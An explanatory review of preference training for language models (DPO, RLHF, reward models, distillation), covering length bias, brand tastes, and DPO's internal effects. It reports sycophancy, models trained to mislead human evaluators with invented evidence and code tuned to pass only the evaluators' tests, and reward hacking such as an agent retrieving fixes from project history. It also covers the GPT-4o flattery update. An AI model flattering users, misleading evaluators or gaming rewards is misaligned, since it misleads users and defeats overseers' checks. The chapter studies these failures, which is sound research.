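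Two of the datasets made Tülu worse. Both paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with responses from another strong model, of 32 or 14 billion parameters. During training, the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall does more harm when both responses are much better than the model's own, because DPO then makes good behaviour less likely. Tang and colleagues had also found little improvement from training on pairs of responses far better than the starting model's.

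### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

The larger model in a pair differs from the smaller one in more than quality, and DPO can amplify those other differences too. Developers of the open model OLMo 3 used delta learning for about half of its preference data, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues tested OLMo on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with messages like "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

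Blank and colleagues then trained on the delta learning pairs alone, which raised the rate to 35%. Training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. Qwen3 32B gave in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

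The preference data contains almost no sycophancy for a filter to remove. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs in the full dataset involve a user correcting a fact, and in those the chosen and rejected responses both comply. Chosen responses agree with the user no more often than rejected ones do. When exactly one response endorses a user's false claim, it is the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs ranked as most responsible for the model's sycophancy, using a method based on its internal activations, did not reduce it.

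KTO, ORPO and SimPO produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while imitating the chosen responses increased it by less than half as much as DPO did. This supports the idea that the contrast within pairs is the main cause. It is less certain that sycophancy itself transfers. Larger models were often more sycophantic, so the students may have learned some other trait of large models, such as obeying an instruction to correct themselves. The test also covers only short factual questions and students with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

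Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that a preference label records which response is better but not why, so training can reinforce other traits of the model that wrote the better response.

### Brand preferences

A language model asked to name a running shoe brand will probably say Nike, but if asked to recommend some and then pick one, it will probably choose Brooks. In 26 of the 42 product categories in *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026), the brand that 102 models most often picked differed from the one they most often named. For instance, they most often named Chrome but picked Firefox, and most often named Delta but picked Singapore Airlines.

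Parikh looked for the origin of these choices in three open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Parikh gave each version a list of three brands and measured the probability of the brand that most models pick relative to the one they name. SFT had little effect on this measure, but DPO raised it by 24 points for OLMo 3 7B, 11 for Tülu 3 8B and 16 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

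The preference data contains almost no examples to copy. Parikh searched OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs for requests that mention one of the 26 categories along with a word such as "recommend" or "best". Among the matches, only three chosen responses and one rejected response named the picked brand first.

One possible source is the AI judge, GPT-4o, which rated the responses in Tülu 3's preference data. Parikh therefore looked at categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the one Tülu's pretrained model favours. In these categories, DPO moved Tülu towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). This modestly supports the judge explanation, but Parikh used a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. Models also tend to converge on the same picks, so Tülu may have moved towards brands that many models, including GPT-4o, recommend.

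OLMo 3's preference data has no single judge, so Parikh used the favourite brands of Qwen3 32B, because that model wrote the chosen responses in about half the pairs. The two OLMo models moved by −4 and +3 points, and neither change is distinguishable from zero.

The preference data could still affect brand preferences indirectly. It may contain associations that the search missed, such as praise for privacy or craftsmanship in answers that have nothing to do with shopping. A judge's preference for answers that seem carefully thought out could also generalise to brands. The change in taste extends beyond brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% after pretraining, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO. Traits of the models that wrote the chosen responses could also matter, as they appear to for sycophancy.

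Retraining a model with a different judge would test that explanation more directly, but Parikh did not do this. The timing is also uncertain for OLMo 3 7B. When Parikh sampled answers from it, the share choosing the picked brand rose only from 34% to 36% with DPO, then to 42% with reinforcement learning.

### A reward for length alone

Length is a much simpler difference between responses than taste. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of RLHF's apparent benefit it could explain. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three tasks, once with a learned reward model and once with the reward

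1 − | length / target − 1 |

If the target is 156 tokens, a 156-token response scores 1 point and a 78-token response scores 0.5, regardless of content. The table shows how often AI judges preferred each model's responses to the SFT model's.

| Preference data | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of 8 SFT responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human labels) | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange (votes) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
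| RLCD (AI-generated pairs) | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced essentially all of the gain. With 500 prompts for each task, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

But length alone did not determine the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens but won less often than the length-only policy's responses, which averaged 118. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training cut the policy's win rate on RLCD from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy adds description to reach the target length.

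They also compared responses of similar length from before and after ordinary PPO training. Only 2% of the increase in the learned reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The rest came from longer responses.

Part of the length bias was in the preference data, where always choosing the longer response would match the labels 56% to 63% of the time. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, then trained new reward models. On Stack Exchange, the resulting policy wrote shorter responses (148 tokens instead of 257) and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD it won only 44%, and its reward model still favoured length. With length balanced, the WebGPT reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, so it had learned little else from the pairs.

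These results show that the three learned reward models added little that the AI judges valued beyond what a length target could achieve. The reward models were weak, especially on WebGPT, where the original one was 61.5% accurate. A better reward model might add more, and human judges might notice improvements that the AI judges missed.

### New abilities or a change of style

If rewarding length works about as well as rewarding quality, preference training may mostly change how a model presents what it already knows. *LIMA* (2023) proposed a broader version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. *LIMA* supported this by showing that SFT on 1,000 carefully selected examples could turn a pretrained model into a capable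 assistant. The experiment involved no preference training, so it supports the hypothesis for preference pairs only indirectly.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared LIMA's 1,000 general chat examples with 1,000 task-specific examples. The task-specific examples produced much better results on GSM8K and on questions that require combining several facts, so a helpful style is not enough for these tasks. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier studies had not measured how much of alignment is superficial. In its own test, adapting only a model's output layer did not give good results on reasoning tasks.

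Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the pretrained model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If it is short, the task is superficial for that model. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 72.2% on the maths benchmark GSM8K. No pretrained model in the study scored above 29.6% without adaptation. Half a kilobyte cannot contain much mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the model.

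The same study also provides evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get the pretrained 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 to score at most 58.4% on GSM8K, even with programs of several gigabytes. The model scored 82.8% after its developers' full post-training. However, a better program might have closed the gap, and the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. The comparison also covers SFT and every later stage, so it does not isolate the effect of preference training.

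### What DPO changes inside the network

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of preference training alone. They used DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. On prompts designed to provoke abuse, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Each neuron in the layers Lee and colleagues studied adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state when a particular input pattern activates it. Some of these vectors make insults and obscenities more likely. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, but it made small changes across earlier layers that shifted the internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less. When the researchers made seven of these neurons ten times more sensitive to their input patterns, the toxicity score returned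 to 0.458, which showed that DPO had made the model less likely to write toxic text without removing its ability to do so.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activation levels, which reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Nearly half of these shifts pushed towards toxicity, but the others outweighed them. This corrects Lee and colleagues' account of which neurons matter, but the weights again barely changed.

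The superficial view can most easily explain the suppression of a behaviour, because the model could already write non-toxic text. Delta learning is harder to explain this way, since DPO also improved Tülu on tests with checkable answers. The table shows how scores changed from the SFT model after training on the pairs from the two small Qwen models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Change in points |
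|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Chat, with an AI judge | +23.9 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | +11.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | +7.4 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | +2.1 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | +0.8 |
| HumanEval | Programming | −1.8 |

The largest gain was in chat, and recall of facts changed little, as the superficial view predicts. The mathematics gains are too large to be explained by a change of tone, but they don't prove that DPO taught Tülu new mathematics. If the SFT model could already solve the additional problems sometimes, DPO may only have made it do so more reliably. Sampling many answers to each problem from both versions would help distinguish the two explanations.

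## What human evaluators approve

A reward model can fail because it predicts raters' choices badly or because raters approve wrong answers. In the second case, even a reward model that predicted every choice perfectly would reward wrong answers. Experiments with human evaluators have found both problems. People easily rejected the garbled summaries of an over-optimised policy, but on harder tasks they accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained than before.

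### Raters reject over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation with human judges in 2020, two years before the first gold-model experiments. They used PPO to train several summarisation policies against the same reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit posters themselves.

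Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. One of the over-optimised policies was 250 nats from the starting model, far past the turning point of about 10 nats that OpenAI later reported. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended "pls halp". Most of its published samples followed the same template but still gave the rough gist of the post.

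These summaries were visibly bad even without close reading, so the fault lay in the reward model, not the raters. The reward model also overvalued length more than the raters did. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about three quarters of the time, while the larger reward model gave it the higher score less than two thirds of the time.

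The labellers were reliable partly because the researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their judgements. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). In OpenAI's previous summarisation project, labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

Summaries may have become harder to judge as they improved. Labellers agreed on 71% of pairs of summaries from the SFT model but on 60% of pairs from the policy trained with human feedback. The second figure has a standard error of about six points, so the drop could be due to chance.

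### Convincing arguments for false beliefs

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people and reward models prefer the truth when the alternative is persuasive. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that ostriches bury their heads in the sand, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The possible replies were a bare correction ("I don't think that's right"), a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic paragraph supporting the misconception. The researchers produced the sycophantic paragraphs by telling a model to deceive people and keeping the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so these replies were more carefully selected to persuade than an ordinary assistant's usually are.

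The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 usually preferred an explained correction of a misconception to a sycophantic reply, but for the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. It also scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions, but this is weak evidence that it favours flattery, because a bare correction gives the user no information.

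Five crowdworkers also compared the explained correction with the sycophantic reply for each misconception. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's belief and had been told not to look anything up, so their mistakes are better evidence that they could not tell which reply was true than that they liked being agreed with.

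Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to repeat such misattributions, and its feedback on a piece of writing depended more on whether the user liked the piece.

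Sharma and colleagues then gave the reward model a conversation that began with the user asking for truthful answers, and it consistently selected less sycophantic responses. The request contained no facts about the questions, so the reward model must already have been able to detect some of the falsehoods it was rewarding.

In a further test, a model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, a judge that always picked a truthful reply when one existed would still have picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time. The Claude 2 reward model picked one about 75% of the time, so for around half of these misconceptions it chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

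Sycophancy may have sources other than approval. It was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Pretrained models rarely dropped an answer they had given when the user objected, but every version with further training, which includes SFT as well as preference training, did so at least sometimes.

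### Training that makes errors harder to spot

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known answers to measure separately whether people approved of the answers and whether the answers were correct, before and after PPO.

- Reading: a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.
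- Programming: a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

For the reading task, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a specialised one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

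The table shows how the evaluators' judgements of 250 questions per task changed with training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
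| Programming, two tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the specialised reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

On the reading task, the model learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue consistently for one answer. Before training, its argument for a wrong answer sometimes shifted to defending the other one. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the program written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. But it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier program typically failed the first one.

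Carelessness does not explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). Most evaluators, including nine of the ten programmers, got worse at judging the model's output.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based directly on correctness instead of imitated human judgement. Compared with the models trained on imitated approval, these gave more correct answers, and evaluators accepted far fewer of their wrong ones. The problem therefore came partly from the reward, not from reinforcement learning alone.

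### How closely this resembles professional labelling

In some ways the evaluators were better than typical raters. The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten programmers were university students with experience in Python. The evaluators also faced checks that Chatbot Arena's anonymous voters do not. The researchers dropped 20 other recruits during training, including some who simply agreed with the model, and paid readers twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one.

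The time limits were much less realistic, especially for reading. An average passage had about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators only had time to search for relevant parts, and even before the model was fine-tuned, they were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options. A labelling firm that allowed an hour per question would probably catch more of the invented evidence.

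The rewards were also weak. A developer who had the full test suite would use it instead of two easy tests. For the reading task, the paper lists the question, the answer options and the argument as training inputs, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the specialised reward model could not check an argument against the text and could score it only on how convincing it sounded. Some of the trained model's arguments do quote the passage, so the list may be incomplete.

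Preference labellers also usually compare two responses, whereas these evaluators judged one at a time. Labellers who see a correct answer beside a wrong one might notice an error they would otherwise miss.

The study shows that a standard algorithm can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. The effect could be much smaller at a company with expert labellers and longer deadlines. But such a company's models would also produce more difficult work, and at some point its labellers would again run short of time or knowledge. Spot checks by the developers may not help, because the developers can be misled in the same way.

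### Why users like answers that agree with them

People may also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied advice about personal conflicts, where an assistant can please users by telling them they were right. The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged that the poster behaved badly. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

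Two experiments then measured how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how average ratings differed between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions.

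| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. Training on these ratings would reward answers that made people less willing to apologise.

The real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right and deserved the support. The experiment also measured the intentions people reported straight after the chat, not what they later did. But the effect on quality ratings was the same size in the experiment with imagined conflicts, where a consensus of Reddit users had judged the person to be wrong.

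In another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

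People do not always prefer a more flattering assistant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with one instructed to be objective and two instructed to be sycophantic. On five-point scales, the ordinary assistant averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, higher than both sycophantic versions and the objective one, which averaged 3.76 and 3.73. Participants may have noticed the flattery. In experiments for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher for sycophancy than other chatbots.

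Direct evidence of this kind is recent. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier research for measuring sycophancy without asking how people perceive it.

### Three errors and their remedies

These experiments point to three different errors, which can occur together.

| Error | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters lack the time or knowledge to judge | Their choices change when they get more time, better tools or the right answer | Experts, longer deadlines, assistance, automatic checks |
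| Raters value something more than accuracy | Their choices stay the same when they know the right answer | Separate ratings for accuracy, new instructions, different raters |
| The reward model misreads the raters | Raters reject responses that it scores highly | New comparisons of the current policy's responses, a better reward model |

New comparisons can help correct a reward model that wrongly predicts raters' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues trained their next reward model on about 12,000 comparisons that included summaries by policies optimised against the previous one. But new comparisons do not correct the raters' own mistakes.

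Asking several raters and taking a majority vote helps if each is usually right. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with a single labeller 78% of the time and with the majority of at least three labellers 84% of the time. But voting increases errors when most raters are fooled. On the reading task, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model was trained with the specialised reward and 65% after. If every rater independently had the same chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of five would accept about 33% of wrong answers before training and about 76% after.

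To give better information to raters who lack time or knowledge, researchers have proposed AI assistants that criticise an answer, write test cases or debate each other in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. The same approach had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model.

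Giving people more time would not help much when they know an answer is one-sided and like it anyway. Developers can instead ask a different question, such as whether each claim is true, or ask people who have no stake in the conflict. They could also ask users again a week later, when the comfort of being told they were right may have faded. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o.

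The wording of the criteria also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an AI judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasising them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, whereas randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

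Some of the qualities raters value besides accuracy do make an answer better. A person describing a bereavement may reasonably prefer a reply that shows understanding to one that corrects a date. Developers have to decide how much such qualities should count, and separate ratings for accuracy and warmth at least let them see when a policy improves on one but gets worse on the other.

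## Evidence from released models

Companies release models with more than a trillion parameters to hundreds of millions of people, a far larger scale than that of any experiment discussed so far. But developers usually change many parts of the training at once and release only the final model, so their records are better evidence that a failure happened than of what caused it.

### Post-training recipes since 2024

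DPO was central to two influential recipes from 2024. Meta trained Llama 3 in several rounds. In each round, people compared responses, a reward model trained on those comparisons was used to pick the best of several responses for SFT, and Meta then applied DPO. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI added reinforcement learning after DPO. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this recipe applied to models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The last stage for these models used PPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH, and on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The institute kept this order of stages for OLMo 3 in 2025.

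*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs DeepSeek's decisions in developing R1 from the company's report of January 2025. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model and rewarding correct answers and the right format. It used no learned reward model because its researchers found that the policy might exploit one in large-scale training. They also abandoned process reward models, which score each step of a solution, partly for the same reason. The released version of R1 did use reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness, so DeepSeek had ruled them out only for reasoning tasks.

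By November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) described reinforcement learning with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training. Open-ended tasks still require some kind of judge. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes combining verifiable rewards with a rubric reward that the model gives to its own outputs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, uses a public reward model. Its developers chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would score the policy's own responses. The controlled comparisons also found that much of the advantage of online training came from using those responses.

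| Model | Date | Training after SFT | Judge for open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | DPO, in several rounds | People, and a reward model trained on their choices |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | DPO, then PPO with verifiable rewards | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | GRPO, with verifiable rewards for reasoning | Reward models |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Reinforcement learning with verifiable and rubric rewards | The model itself |
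| OLMo 3 | November 2025 | DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | None for about half of the preference pairs, where the larger model's response counts as better |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | GRPO for specialists, then distillation | The model itself, using rubrics |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | GRPO, then distillation from specialists | A reward model that reasons before scoring |
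| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | Reinforcement learning, partly against a reward model | An open reward model with 8 billion parameters |

None of the stages in the table uses KTO, ORPO or SimPO, although all three did well in their own developers' tests. Eight recipes are a small sample, and companies seldom explain which methods they tried and rejected. The table does not show that DPO is worse than what replaced it. DeepSeek and NVIDIA had far more computing power in 2026 than most DPO users, and they were training models to carry out long tasks with tools, for which stored pairs of responses are poorly suited.

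Most published recipes train on a mixture of datasets, which hides what each one contributes. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* instead trains NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model on five sets of expert-written tasks, one at a time, with no KL penalty or further SFT, and compares each result with the original model under the same conditions. Training on software engineering tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a test of repairing real code, from 86.9% to 92.1%. This is good evidence that the tasks and the training together helped, but it doesn't show whether another method would have done as well on the same tasks.

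### Merging specialists by distillation

The newest recipes add a final stage in which a single student model learns to imitate several specialist models. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists for DeepSeek-V4, each with SFT and then GRPO in one subject, before training the student (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). NVIDIA did much the same for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Moonshot AI trained the 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* (2026) with reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter analysis, it had nine teachers, one for each combination of domain and level of reasoning effort.

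In this kind of training, called on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher for that subject calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. In NVIDIA's version the student earns

token reward = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

Every token gets its own reward. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the reward is about −1.4. DeepSeek found that using only the sampled token's probabilities made the updates noisy and often unstable, so its version compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

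The formula is the KL penalty from the RLHF pipeline, with β set to 1, the teacher replacing the reference policy, and no other reward. The student moves towards its teacher much as an RLHF policy moves towards π\*, except that developers can compute the teacher's probabilities.

This changes how over-optimisation could reach the final model. During distillation, the student has no reward model to exploit and is not rewarded for going beyond its teacher. But if the chat teacher has already learned to flatter its judge, a student that imitates it well will flatter users too, even though the last stage of training contains no preference data that would explain the flattery.

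NVIDIA published scores after each stage, which is unusual for a large released model.

| Benchmark | SFT | After reinforcement learning | After distillation | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TauBench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| OmniScience (avoiding invented answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
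| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| HLE (expert questions, no tools) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The largest gains are in using tools and in declining to answer when unsure. NVIDIA suggests that distillation works best when the student already sometimes produces the right kind of response, and that it helped less on HLE because the teacher had been trained on data that the student had not. A test on GDPval, a set of professional tasks, supports the first point. Distillation alone raised the student's score from 28.9 to 35.3, while a short round of SFT on the teacher's data followed by distillation raised it to 46.7, close to the teacher's 49.5. The SFT also taught the tasks directly, which may explain part of the gain. None of these scores isolates the effect of the chat teacher's preference training.

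### Reward hacking in the developers' own reports

NVIDIA trained its chat teacher with RLHF and reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made almost no difference, but the larger of their two policies had only 6 billion parameters. NVIDIA is summarising its experience across training runs, which is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but its models are much closer to the ones people use.

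Reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem but left "substantial failure cases". NVIDIA therefore built a new one from the SFT version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, so that the judge would be as capable as the policy. This judge compares two responses and can follow written principles, which the developers could change without retraining it. After each round of RLHF, they looked for weaknesses in the policy and collected data to address them.

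DeepSeek went further and had the policy judge its own answers. For tasks that are hard to verify, it replaced the usual reward model with a generative one that applies rubrics. Reinforcement learning improved the same network's writing and judging together. DeepSeek says the scoring is highly robust and needed only a small set of human annotations. The risk is that the network will have the same blind spots when judging as when writing.

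Verifiable rewards also needed protection. NVIDIA's software engineering teacher model received a reward when hidden tests passed, but it could sometimes find the correct fix in the project's later history. NVIDIA deleted that history from the training environment and blocked commands that could re-download it. It also gave malformed tool calls negative advantages, because they could otherwise be rewarded when the tests passed.

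The order of training may also matter. In December 2025, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reported that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them in stages. Six months later, NVIDIA found that adding more tasks left too few examples of each in a batch, so it kept the mixed stage and trained specialists after it.

Rufus-Air used a length penalty to counter the best-known weakness of reward models, their bias towards long responses. The penalty lowers the reward model's score for an over-long response only if that score is positive. Rufus-Air also tracked the reward model's score on held-out prompts every five steps. A rising score on these prompts helps rule out overfitting to the training prompts, but an over-optimised policy would also score well, because the score is still the proxy reward.

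### What developers do not disclose

Models with downloadable weights do not come with a full account of their training data. DeepSeek (2026) states in V4's model card that its research team produced the question-and-answer pairs used for fine-tuning, and that a small portion may be based on user input. The card omits who judged the answers and what instructions they followed, so outsiders cannot audit the preferences as researchers have audited HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena.

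Developers of closed models disclose less. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. OpenAI outlined its process for ChatGPT only because an update had gone wrong. The process starts with SFT on good responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published behaviour guidelines and whether users like the response. The outline omits the algorithm and the weight of each signal, although OpenAI says the weights shape the model's behaviour.

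### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

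OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May, gave more detail. The update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

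OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

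When the weight rises from 20% to 30%, the candid answer still scores higher. After a second increase of the same size, the flattering answer scores higher and the policy learns to flatter. Testing each change alone would not have revealed this. The real update was more complicated because it also involved memory and fresher data, which were not reward signals.

OpenAI released the update because it gave favourable test results more weight than the doubts of some expert testers. Its offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. People also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The expert testers with doubts said that the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for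 sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy either.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating that training had just optimised the model for. It also measured side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test, so good test results could not show that the training had worked as intended. OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

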